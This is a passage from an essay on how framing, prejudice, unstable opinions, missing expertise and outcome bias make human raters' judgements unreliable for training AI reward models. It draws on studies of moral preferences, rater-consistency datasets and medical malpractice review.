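Demaree-Cotton thinks that philosophers have made too much of these results. She was answering Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who argues that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without supporting arguments. She listed 30 statistically significant effects and worked out that, on average, about 20% of people would have changed their answer under a different framing. Sinnott-Armstrong had said that a belief isn't justified if it has a 45% chance of being wrong, and 20% is well below that. She also points out that most of the experiments use strange dilemmas, on which people probably have weak opinions. Research outside ethics suggests that wording matters less when people feel strongly.

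She left out the disease problem because participants say which programme they favour, not which is morally right. Leaving it out may be reasonable in a debate about moral intuition, but it is less reassuring for an AI developer, because raters usually have to say which of two things they prefer, which is much like the task in the disease problem.

McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, object that Demaree-Cotton missed many studies and that a difference between two groups doesn't show how likely a particular person is to switch. An average of 20% could mean that everybody is swayed one time in five, or that a fifth of people are swayed every time. Demaree-Cotton raises both possibilities herself and suspects the truth is somewhere in between.

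The two sides are closer on the numbers than their conclusions suggest. For a question that divides people evenly, $d = 0.50$ corresponds to a difference of about 20 percentage points, the same as Demaree-Cotton's average, and the corrected figure of 0.22 to only about 9 points. They disagree mostly about how much error is tolerable, and McDonald and colleagues accept that experiments alone can't settle this question.

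For a developer, it matters a great deal whether the wording changes the majority's answer. If 95% of people condemn an act of cruelty, a shift of 20 points still leaves a large majority against it, but a shift of 10 points is enough to make the reward model favour the other reply when only 55% prefer the first. In nine of Demaree-Cotton's 30 results, more than half of the participants accepted a judgement under one presentation and fewer than half did under the other. So even if she is right that most individual judgements stay the same when the presentation changes, the majority's answer to a close question may change. A developer can look for such cases by giving different raters different wordings of the same question.

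### When the numbers change and the answer doesn't

People can also fail to respond to a difference that should matter. In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to keep migratory birds out of ponds of waste oil. Different groups read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. On average they offered $80, $78 and $88 respectively. Kahneman explained this by saying that people picture one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and offer an amount that reflects how they feel about that picture.

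Critics pointed out that the oil company Exxon had paid for the study after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, when similar surveys threatened to increase the damages it owed. They also noted that the questionnaire told people the three numbers were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. Someone who cared about the survival of the population could reasonably see these as three small losses and offer similar amounts to prevent them.

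In a 1997 review of tests of this kind, the economist Richard Carson found that people in most of them offered more money to protect more. The offers often rise much less than the quantity does, but that isn't necessarily a mistake. A household that would give $80 to save 2,000 birds can't be expected to give $8,000 to save 200,000. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the one the bird study is famous for. People often give large numbers too little weight when they see only one, but they don't usually ignore quantity altogether.

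Side-by-side comparisons help people take numbers into account. People who see both options would rather save 200,000 birds than 2,000 at the same price. But the options in RLHF comparisons often differ in several ways at once. If one plan saves 20,000 birds and the other saves a beautiful lake, a rater may weigh the plans just as she would if the first saved 200,000 birds.

### Prejudice

In the previous section, an employer who always favoured his own religion passed every test of consistency. A researcher can still detect such a prejudice by changing the applicant's religion and nothing else. Framing experiments use the same method, but applying it to prejudice requires a stronger moral assumption. Hardly anyone thinks the wording of a question should decide who lives, but the employer may sincerely believe that he should favour applicants of his own religion.

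In a 2004 paper, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used this method to study race. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, and randomly gave each one a name common among white Americans, such as Emily or Greg, or a name common among black Americans, such as Lakisha or Jamal. Employers called back 9.7% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.5% of those with black-sounding names. Extra qualifications also helped the first group more than the second.

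Because the names were assigned at random, differences between the résumés can't explain the gap. But the experiment doesn't show what employers were thinking. Critics pointed out that a name such as Lakisha may also suggest a poorer family, so some employers may have been reacting to class.

Later experiments have also found a gap, but its size varies. In 2017, Lincoln Quillian and colleagues combined American hiring experiments going back to 1989 and found that white applicants received 36% more callbacks than equally qualified black applicants. In a much larger experiment published in 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to some of the largest American companies. Black-sounding names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, a relative drop of a little under a tenth. About a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half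 of the lost replies.

Many of these employers would presumably have said, if asked, that race shouldn't affect who gets an interview. So a person can answer a general question correctly and still give biased answers about particular cases. This is a problem for the plan to learn values from judgements of particular cases, because a reward model trained on these employers' decisions would use the applicant's name to help predict them.

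### Fast and slow thinking

Researchers have described many other biases that push answers in one direction. Doctors judge the same treatment more harshly when the patient did badly, raters like flattery, and people favour evidence for what they already believe. Irving and Askell link such biases to fast, heuristic Type 1 thinking, which they expect most direct answers to reflect. They would like an AI system to learn from a combination of this and slow, deliberate Type 2 thinking.

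A well-known puzzle shows the difference between Type 1 and Type 2 thinking. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. On the usual account, Type 1 thinking produces the wrong answer, and Type 2 corrects it if the person checks.

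The psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in 2018 that the mind doesn't divide neatly into two types of thinking, because the features attributed to Type 1 (being fast, effortless, unconscious and unintentional) often don't occur together. An experienced driver, for instance, steers with little effort but intentionally. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich had already defended a narrower version of the two-type theory in 2013. They define Type 2 thinking by its use of working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they reason. On this definition, speed and error are only typical of Type 1 thinking, and Evans and Stanovich reject the idea that all mistakes come from it.

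Some evidence also suggests that deliberation doesn't usually work by correcting a bad first answer. In a study published in 2019, Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people for a quick answer to moral dilemmas while they were trying to remember a pattern, which left little capacity for deliberate thought. The participants then answered again with as much time as they wanted. Most of those who finally chose to sacrifice one person to save several had made the same choice the first time. Bago and De Neys also found that many of the people who solved the bat-and-ball puzzle had the right answer from the start.

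Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, points out that framing effects have held up well, while priming effects have repeatedly failed to replicate. Social psychologists used to claim that holding a hot drink or sitting at a dirty desk could "prime" a person to make different moral judgements. These findings once seemed to support the view that the fast system is weak and suggestible. Knobe concludes that moral judgements are not as unstable as psychologists once thought.

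Knobe suggests that people have stable intuitions that contradict one another. When he thinks about the disease problem, he feels that the certain programme is right under one wording, that the risky one is right under the other, and that the wording can't make a difference. He feels all three at once, much as a visual illusion persists after the viewer knows it is an illusion.

If Knobe is right, we can predict a rater's answer to the disease problem from its wording, so the error is systematic. Telling her to slow down may help her notice that her intuitions contradict each other. She would still have to decide which one to give up, and thinking for longer may not weaken any of them.

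## Do people have an opinion before they are asked?

Irving and Askell's list leaves out a more basic difficulty. On some questions, a rater may have no view until somebody asks, and then give an answer because the task requires one. A biased, ignorant or hurried rater, by contrast, still has values that she could apply better.

### Answers without opinions

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse published results from a survey in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 or so in 20 who would have done so if everyone had flipped a coin.

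Converse found that people's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third just as well as their answers in the second did. If people had been changing their minds between interviews, their answers should have differed more after four years than after two. He proposed that most people either have a firm opinion and always give it, or have no opinion and in effect pick a side at random each time. Researchers call the second group's answers non-attitudes.

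If a share $s$ of people have a firm opinion and the rest guess, the chance that a person takes the same side twice is

$$s + \frac{1 - s}{2}$$

Setting this to 13/20 gives $s = 0.3$, so seven people in ten would be guessing. This is only an illustration, because Converse's two-group model fitted the question of whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electrical power almost perfectly, but fitted the others less well. Guessers are also hard to identify, because a quarter of them would take the same side three times in a row by chance. On these figures, they would make up more than a third of everyone who did so.

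In 1975, the political scientist Christopher Achen argued that vague questions caused much of this instability. Someone who wants the government to build houses but not power stations can't express both opinions if a question lumps the two together. Comparing two specific replies from a chatbot is usually a clearer task, but Ghafouri and colleagues expect more non-attitudes when raters judge abstract or unfamiliar matters, such as whether a reply is politically neutral.

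### Preferences made on the spot

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question, from whatever considerations come to mind. Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews the evidence that people often form preferences this way. Much of it comes from preference reversals, in which people rank the same two options differently depending on how they are asked to respond.

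Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one such experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, using chips worth 25 cents each. One pair of bets looked like this:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 11/12, to win 12 chips | 1/12, to lose 24 chips | 9 chips gained |
| Long shot | 2/12, to win 79 chips | 10/12, to lose 5 chips | 9 chips gained |

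Participants first chose between a safe bet and a long shot, and later gave the lowest price at which they would sell each one. About half chose the safe bet, but 87% of them put a higher price on the long shot.

Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at 8 chips and the long shot at 15. Her answers imply that she should be willing to buy the long shot for 15 chips, swap it for the safe bet, and sell the safe bet for 8. She would lose 7 chips without playing either bet. Some participants stuck to their answers even when the experimenters repeatedly took money from them in this way.

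People seem to use different methods for the two tasks. When they set a price, they start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough for the risk. When they choose, they give more weight to the chance of winning. As this explanation predicts, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24% in a later experiment when the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners, which are harder to translate into a price.

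The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate preference reversals, in which people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. They paid participants, let them say that they were indifferent, and ruled out a dozen or so other explanations, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers eventually eliminated them in markets that repeated the task, gave feedback and harshly penalised inconsistency. It is hard to say whether those participants discovered what they wanted or merely learned to avoid the penalty.

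An AI developer could have the same problem, because raters might prefer reply A in a comparison but give reply B the higher score. As with the two prices for a coffee mug, the conflict alone doesn't show whether to discard the comparison or the scores.

A constructed preference carries some information, unlike a non-attitude. The woman in the casino cares about both the odds and the prize, and the question changes only how much weight she gives each. Her error is therefore systematic, not random as it would be if she were only guessing.

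### The same two patients, asked again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested how stable moral choices are by asking people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients. Six of those pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise them.

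The larger of the two experiments had 52 participants in the analysis. They departed from their own usual answer 1% of the time or less on three repeated pairs that nearly everyone judged alike, and 12–14% of the time on three that they disagreed about. Only five participants gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

Careless clicking doesn't explain this well. Participants were asked to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer to give answers that differed from their usual one. For one pair, these took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer.

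Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with many more people. They described each patient by eight features and analysed 404 participants who had completed at least three sessions, typically about two days apart. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. Here are an easier one and a harder one:

| Feature | Easier pair: A | Easier pair: B | Harder pair: A | Harder pair: B |
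|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent children | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Years of life gained | 15 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Years on the waiting list | 1 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Weekly working hours after transplant | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Alcoholic drinks a day before diagnosis | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Past serious crimes | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weight | morbidly obese | normal | normal | underweight |
| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 10% | 3% | 2% | 1% |

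In the easier pair, patient A is ahead only on years of life gained, while in the harder pair each patient is ahead on four features. On average, participants changed their answer to the same pair around 6–20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

Even 20% is more than it sounds, because the figure counts departures from the answer a person gave most often. Over six presentations, someone who flipped a coin every time would depart from their most common answer about 34% of the time, rather than 50%.

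A person can have a preference and still give unstable answers. Keswani and colleagues used each participant's other choices between patients to estimate how much weight the participant gave to each feature. Participants changed their answers more often when these weights gave the two patients nearly equal scores. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts this for anyone with a weak preference.

### Four kinds of response

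Ghafouri and colleagues think developers should find out what raters' answers contain before deciding how to combine them. They sort the answers into four kinds. The examples below come from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies. In each example, one person rated the same reply more than once.

| Kind of response | What it is | Example | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
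| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | A friendly reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater weighs real considerations, but differently each time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the reply or misunderstood the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words, rated 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
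| Genuine preference | The rater's answer reflects her values, even if they aren't fully settled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, rated 63 and 85 | Train on it |

To tell these apart, they propose four tests of consistency:

- Ask the same question again later. Large changes suggest a non-attitude.
- Reword the question without changing its meaning. Large changes suggest a constructed preference.
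- Show the same two replies in the opposite order. A changed choice suggests that the rater is taking shortcuts.
- Ask several questions about the same value. Answers that don't fit together suggest that she has no settled position on it.

None of the tests detects when raters interpret the question differently from each other, as long as each rater is consistent. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean "informative" and another to mean "comforting". Both would pass, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values.

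Ghafouri and colleagues found 136 cases in PRISM in which someone rated replies to the same or nearly the same prompt at least 15 points apart. The replies were different in more than half of these cases, so the different ratings may have been justified. The person had rated the same reply from the same model in only 44 cases. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

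These numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues classified only inconsistent ratings. They also provide much less evidence about values than about small talk. All 25 non-attitudes concerned pleasantries, such as greetings and thanks, or factual questions. This is partly because the researchers looked for cases where they could imagine no reason to prefer one rating to another. Only four of the 44 cases involved moral or political values, and the researchers classified three of those as constructed preferences and the other as genuine.

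Ghafouri and colleagues' second dataset, PluriHarms, is closer to the questions that matter for AI safety. In it, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so the researchers looked for pairs of requests with the same meaning. They found three such pairs, and in 16.7% of cases a person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to increase the reactor's power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

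Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a constructed preference that depended on the wording. But a rater who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor could easily think the second request was ordinary engineering. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent and may have understood them better than the raters did.

### What would a filter throw away?

A developer might respond by removing the least consistent raters. To see what difference this would make, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater and theme:

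$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of the same rater's scores for random requests}}$$

Variance measures how spread out the scores are. A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores for requests on one theme vary about as much as her scores for unrelated requests.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing raters with high ratios reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. They also report that it changed average ratings by about 13 points out of 100. Both figures need some care. The 13 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half. If everyone rated the same requests, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only half that gap, or 6 to 7 points.

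The 18.6% figure is harder to trace. In a simulation that drew five raters at a time, the majority verdict changed for 17 requests when all five came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. The paper doesn't explain how it gets from these counts to that figure. It also doesn't compare them with the count for a randomly chosen half of the raters, though drawing from a random half would change some close verdicts too.

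Raters with lower ratios tended to judge requests as more harmful, and the correlation was strong (−0.65). If a high ratio is a sign of unreliable judgement, unreliable raters tend to be too lenient, so adding more of them won't cancel the error.

But a high ratio can also be a sign of good judgement, because the formula compares scores for different requests, not repeated scores for the same one. Suppose a theme contains five requests about privacy, ranging from a question about where a famous chief executive went to college to one about how to find a stranger's home address. One rater considers each request separately and gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Another dislikes the whole topic and gives them 85, 90, 90, 90 and 95. If each rater's scores for random requests have a variance of 1,000, the first rater's ratio is 1 and the second's is about 0.01, so the filter would remove the first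 rater and keep the second.

This could also explain why the consistent raters were stricter, since some of them may have been reacting to the topic rather than to the request. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics and other personal characteristics did little to predict a rater's ratio, so the filter probably wouldn't remove one demographic group, though it could still remove raters who share a point of view.

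Asking the same question twice avoids the problem with themes, but excluding people whose answers change could also remove careful people. In the larger kidney study, participants who took more features into account changed their answers more often. Those who took longer to decide also did, though the association was weaker. Someone who always gave the kidney to the patient with more children would hardly ever change her answer.

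Repeating some questions is still worthwhile because it costs little. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. A developer could use the results to find questions that many people answer differently the second time, and then reword them or let raters say they can't judge, before blaming the raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting answers would produce a better reward model.

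### Learning or noise?

A rater who changes her answer may have learned something. After comparing a hundred pairs of patients, she might realise that she cares less about their drinking than she first thought. In that case the developer should train on her later answers. If she has grown tired and started looking at only one feature, her earlier answers are better. If her answers vary at random, the developer should use all of them, because the errors will tend to cancel out.

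Keswani and colleagues looked for such differences by fitting a separate model to each participant's choices in each session. They then divided participants by how stable their answers and models were. The 147 people whose answers and models were both stable relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. The 153 for whom both were unstable used many features and kept changing how much weight they gave each one.

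Two results suggest that not all of the change was random. If it had been, sessions a week apart should have agreed as well as sessions a day apart, just as the length of the gap made no difference in Converse's survey. Instead, agreement between a person's models fell slightly as the gap grew (a correlation of −0.12). And when Keswani and colleagues trained models on one session from each of the least stable participants, the models' predictions usually got worse the further ahead they went.

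This shows that some people's choices drifted, but the cause could be tiredness or boredom rather than learning. The participants whose choices stayed stable may have been taking shortcuts, though the evidence is weak. People who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them, and the stable groups claimed to use more features than their choices reflected. If they had decided that the other features didn't matter, they would presumably have said so. But the difference between the groups was barely significant, and it disappeared when participants ranked the features or described their strategy in their own words.

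Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't reveal why a person changed. A study could separate the explanations better by bringing participants back after a long break and showing them their conflicting answers:

| Test | Learning | Tiredness | Random variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the pairs after a month's rest | The later answers persist | The earlier answers return | The answers vary as before |
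| Show the person both answers and ask which she stands by | She usually picks the later one and can say what changed her mind | She usually picks the earlier one | She favours neither the earlier nor the later one |
| Give a random half of participants much shorter sessions | Their answers still change | Their answers change less | Their answers vary as much as other people's |

The second test is the least reliable, because people can invent reasons for a choice after making it. The third is the strongest, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differed to begin with. Shorter sessions would need enough pairs for people to learn from, or they would reduce learning as well as tiredness.

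## What goes wrong when the person does not know the field?

A rater can have settled values and still answer wrongly because she doesn't know enough about the subject. Irving and Askell's example is medical malpractice, which is care that falls below the standard the law requires and injures a patient. Judging a case depends on medical facts and legal rules that she probably doesn't know, but she may feel able to judge it anyway because most people can follow the story of a patient who saw a doctor and came out worse.

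### What a patient has to prove

According to Attaluri, Wirth and colleagues (2023) in *The Anatomy of a Malpractice Lawsuit*, a patient suing a doctor in the United States has to prove four things: that the doctor owed him a duty, that she breached it by giving care below the required standard, that he suffered an injury, and that the breach caused the injury. Jurors only have to find it more than 50% likely that the doctor was negligent.

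Suppose a 52-year-old man sees a doctor about a sore calf two days after a long flight. She diagnoses a pulled muscle and sends him home without a scan. Six days later, a blood clot travels from his leg to his lungs. He survives but now has to stop for breath on the stairs. He asks a chatbot whether this was malpractice, and a rater has to choose between a reply that says yes and one that says no.

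| Step | Medicine | Law | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Little or nothing | Had the doctor accepted him as a patient? | How much responsibility should come with giving advice? |
| Breach | How likely was a clot, and how well do scans detect clots? | Who sets the standard of care? | How many unnecessary scans is it worth doing to find one clot? |
| Injury | Is the clot the reason he is breathless? | Which kinds of harm count? | How bad is it to struggle with stairs? |
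| Causation | Would prompt treatment have prevented the injury? | How likely must that be? | Should he get anything for a lost chance of staying well? |

The duty is clear here because the man had an appointment. It is less clear when somebody only gives advice by phone, and a medical degree doesn't help much in telling the following two cases apart. Attaluri and colleagues describe a physician who advised a mother about her pregnant daughter's abdominal pain. The daughter died of a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, and the court held the physician liable although he had never examined her or spoken to her about the pain. In the other case, a hospital staff member told the mother of a feverish newborn that the baby didn't need immediate attention, but added that the hospital couldn't treat infants. The baby died of meningitis, and the court dismissed the claim because the hospital had never accepted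 the baby as a patient.

Medical knowledge matters more for judging the breach. If 4 in 100 patients like this man have a clot, doctors must scan 25 patients to find one. Whether they should is a value judgement about money, false alarms and the harm from a missed clot. But a rater who thinks the figure is 40 in 100 will probably make that judgement badly, even if her values are sensible.

To prove causation, the man must show that he probably wouldn't have been injured if the doctor hadn't made the mistake. He can show this if prompt treatment prevents seven in ten such injuries, but not if it prevents only four in ten, even though the mistake then took away a 40% chance of staying well. He must also show that a careful doctor could have foreseen the harm. Attaluri and colleagues give the example of malignant hyperthermia, a rare and dangerous reaction to anaesthetics. A patient who has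 this reaction during an operation wouldn't have had it otherwise, but the surgeon may have had no way to foresee it.

A rater who knows a fair amount about each step can still do badly overall. Suppose she is right 80% of the time about each of the four steps, and her mistakes are independent. If the man has a valid claim, she has to be right about all four steps to recognise it, which happens $0.8^4$, or about 41%, of the time, so most raters like her would reject it. If his claim fails at one step, she accepts it only if she is wrong about that step and right about the other three, which happens about 10% of the time. Random mistakes at each step therefore produce a systematic error in the final answer, in favour of the doctor.

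### Usual care or competent care?

The rater also needs to know how good the care had to be. Twentieth-century legal scholars generally held that a doctor met the standard if she did what doctors customarily do. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) describes two main justifications for this rule: lay jurors shouldn't have the power to condemn a practice that most doctors follow, and doctors could be trusted to put patients' interests before their own income.

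Peters thinks both are weak, partly because customs can lag behind the evidence. Fifteen years after a major study showed that strict blood sugar control reduces the long-term complications of diabetes, only one in four diabetic patients was getting the recommended number of tests each year. Under a rule based on custom, a doctor who skipped the tests could defend herself by pointing out that most other doctors skipped them too.

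In 2024, the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, law professors and practising lawyers, approved a new Restatement of malpractice law, a document that courts often cite but don't have to follow. Section 5 sets the standard as the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. Customary practice still counts as evidence, but jurors can find that a common practice isn't good enough. John Zen Jackson, a lawyer who defends healthcare providers, describes the change on the Healthcare Perspectives Blog as roughly a shift from what physicians do to what they should do. Irving and Askell drew the same distinction in the trust game, between how much most trustees return and how much they should.

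Jurors don't get to apply their own idea of competence. A famous exception is *Helling v. Carey*, a 1974 decision of the Washington State Supreme Court. A 32-year-old woman had lost her sight to glaucoma. Eye specialists didn't routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, because only about 1 in 25,000 of them had it. The court found her doctor negligent anyway, because the test was cheap and harmless. In effect, the judges made their own value judgement about whether finding one case was worth 25,000 tests. The new Restatement's drafters called the decision "anomalous". Under section 5, the woman would need to show that other eye specialists considered it incompetent not to test her.

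The Institute did change its standard, but a rater can't assume that the law in the man's state changed with it. By Peters's count, nearly half the states had already given up the custom rule, and many others ignored it in practice. Peters advised the drafters and strongly supports the new wording, so he is not a neutral observer. In *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, Aaron, Robertson and colleagues (2025) point out that states may adopt the new standard at different times or only in part, and they expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now. According to the American Law Institute's *Supreme Court Cites Torts 3d* (2026), the US Supreme Court cited the Restatement in March 2026, but in a free-speech case about conversion therapy, not a malpractice case.

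Some of the new rules would surprise a doctor. Suppose a respected medical guideline recommends a scan for patients like the man with the sore calf. A doctor reading the case might think that skipping the scan was a breach. But under section 6 of the Restatement, a doctor can use a guideline to show that she met the standard, while a patient can't use it to show that she didn't. He needs an expert to testify that her care was incompetent. Stewart and Peck (2025) object in *A Bridge Too Far* that this arrangement lets guidelines protect defendants without giving patients equal use of them.

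### How often do doctors agree with each other?

Jurors learn the standard from expert witnesses. In the United States each side hires its own, which gives the witnesses a reason to disagree, but independent reviewers often disagree too.

Karen Posner and colleagues tested this in the 1990s by having 30 anaesthesiologists review 103 malpractice claims, with two of them judging each claim independently. They agreed on whether the care was appropriate in 62% of the claims. Some of that agreement is luck, because two people who guessed would sometimes guess the same. Researchers correct for this with a measure called kappa:

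$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the reviewers agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each of them gives each answer. Kappa is 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Posner and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.37, so the reviewers' agreement was a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect. This kappa implies that they would have agreed on about 40% of the claims by chance.

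A test of statistical significance can make the same kind of result sound much better. *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988) had 42 anaesthesiologists review 48 reports of accidents, and their agreement on whether the care was appropriate was very unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.0001). This shows only that the agreement was greater than chance, not that it was high, but the researchers took it as a promising sign for shared standards of care.

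Thomas, Lipsitz and Studdert (2002) studied hospital records instead of lawsuits, using three independent reviews of 500 records from Utah and Colorado. Agreement between reviewers (kappa) was 0.40 to 0.41 on whether the patient had suffered an adverse event, meaning an injury due to medical care, but only 0.19 to 0.23 on whether there had been a *negligent* one.

The lower figure may partly reflect how hard negligence is to judge. A reviewer has to decide what caused the injury and also whether the care was good enough, and the second question includes a value judgement. But kappa also tends to be low when reviewers rarely find what they are looking for. Suppose two reviewers each find negligence in 10 of the same 100 records, but only 3 of those records are ones they both picked. They agree on those 3 and on the 83 where neither found negligence, which is 86% of the time. By chance they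 would have agreed 82% of the time, because both usually answer no. Kappa is then 0.04 divided by 0.18, or 0.22. If each had found negligence in half the records, with the same 86% agreement, kappa would have been 0.72.

The low kappa in this example is more informative for a developer than the 86%. When one reviewer finds negligence, the other agrees only three times in ten. If the developer collected only one verdict per record, the other reviewer would disagree with most of the "negligent" labels.

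In the largest of these studies, *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (1996), 127 physicians reviewed patients' records from New York hospitals, producing 7,533 pairs of reviews. The two physicians disagreed completely about whether there had been an adverse event in 12.9% of the pairs, and both found one in only 10%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the records, the rate at which individual physicians found at least slight evidence of an adverse event still ranged from 9.9% to 43.7%. Agreement was highest for wound infections and lowest when the alleged error was a missed diagnosis or a failure to treat, as with the man's sore calf.

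Training, detailed instructions and full records seem to help reviewers agree. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006), reviewers received a day's training, a detailed manual and the insurer's whole file on each claim, and spent an average of 1.6 hours per file. When second reviewers checked a tenth of the files, agreement on whether an error had caused the injury had a kappa of 0.63, although the small number of files makes this estimate imprecise. Kappa was 0.80 for surgery but only 0.42 for missed or delayed diagnoses. These figures don't show that training would bring the same agreement on the legal question of negligence, because the reviewers were judging whether there had been an error.

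Doctors can disagree without any of them being wrong. British courts ask whether a responsible body of similarly competent practitioners would support what the doctor did, and whether that view is logically defensible. Rakha, Shaaban and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual diagnostic framework for evaluating histopathology grey zones*, apply this test to pathologists, who diagnose disease by examining tissue. Two pathologists may give different diagnoses for the same sample, and both may be reasonable. This explains some disagreements about treatment or diagnosis, but it doesn't explain Posner's results as easily. Her reviewers were judging whether the care was appropriate, so they disagreed about where the range of acceptable care ends.

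Collecting several opinions on each case evens out random disagreement between experts, but not a bias that most of them share.

### How the outcome changes the verdict

Outcome bias is the tendency to let the result of a decision affect one's judgement of the decision. For example, people may think a doctor's good decision was a bad one because the patient died.

van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, tested 62 supervisors of trainee doctors in the Netherlands, nearly all of them general practitioners. Each supervisor read six cases in which a trainee settled on one diagnosis without considering or testing for another. In one case, the trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia and never checked for a clot in the lungs. Half the supervisors' cases ended with the patient recovering and half with the patient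 coming to harm because the trainee had missed the right diagnosis. Everything except the ending was identical in the two versions.

The supervisors scored the trainees on a scale from 1 to 10, giving an average of 6.26 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so the harmful outcome moved the average from a pass to a fail. The supervisors then wrote feedback on each case and scored it again, but this didn't change their scores.

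Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, and other biases, added a useful comparison. They gave four cases to 191 Dutch physicians, mostly emergency specialists, and told them that the patient had done well, told them that the patient had done badly, or didn't tell them what happened. The ending made no difference to a headache case in which the care was excellent. In the other three cases, it changed how many physicians considered the care adequate:

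| Case | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the abdominal case, a bad outcome made physicians harsher, while a good one hardly affected them. In the chest case, where the care was poor, most of the effect came from the good outcome, which made physicians more lenient. Years of experience made no clear difference.

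If a physician isn't sure how dangerous a patient's condition was, harm to the patient is some evidence that it was dangerous, but one patient is very little evidence. In the abdominal case, physicians who didn't know the outcome put the chance of a bad result at about 15%, and those who knew it had been bad put it at about 32%. One bad result would justify that increase if a physician's whole experience of such patients amounted to four people with a 15% rate of bad results, because 0.6 out of four would become 1.6 out of five, or 32%. An emergency physician should be relying on much more than four patients, so one bad result should raise the estimate by much less. Psychologists use the term "hindsight bias" for the exaggerated sense that one would have seen the result coming.

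This matters for malpractice because people who sue have nearly always suffered harm. Expert reviewers' errors will therefore tend to go against the doctor, and severe injuries may make these errors worse. In a 1991 experiment, Robert Caplan and colleagues took 21 anaesthesia cases and made a second version of each, changing only the severity of the injury. According to van Sassen and colleagues, reviewers in that experiment judged care inadequate more often when the injury was permanent. A developer can avoid much of this bias by having reviewers judge the decision before they learn the outcome.

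### Do patients with good claims get paid?

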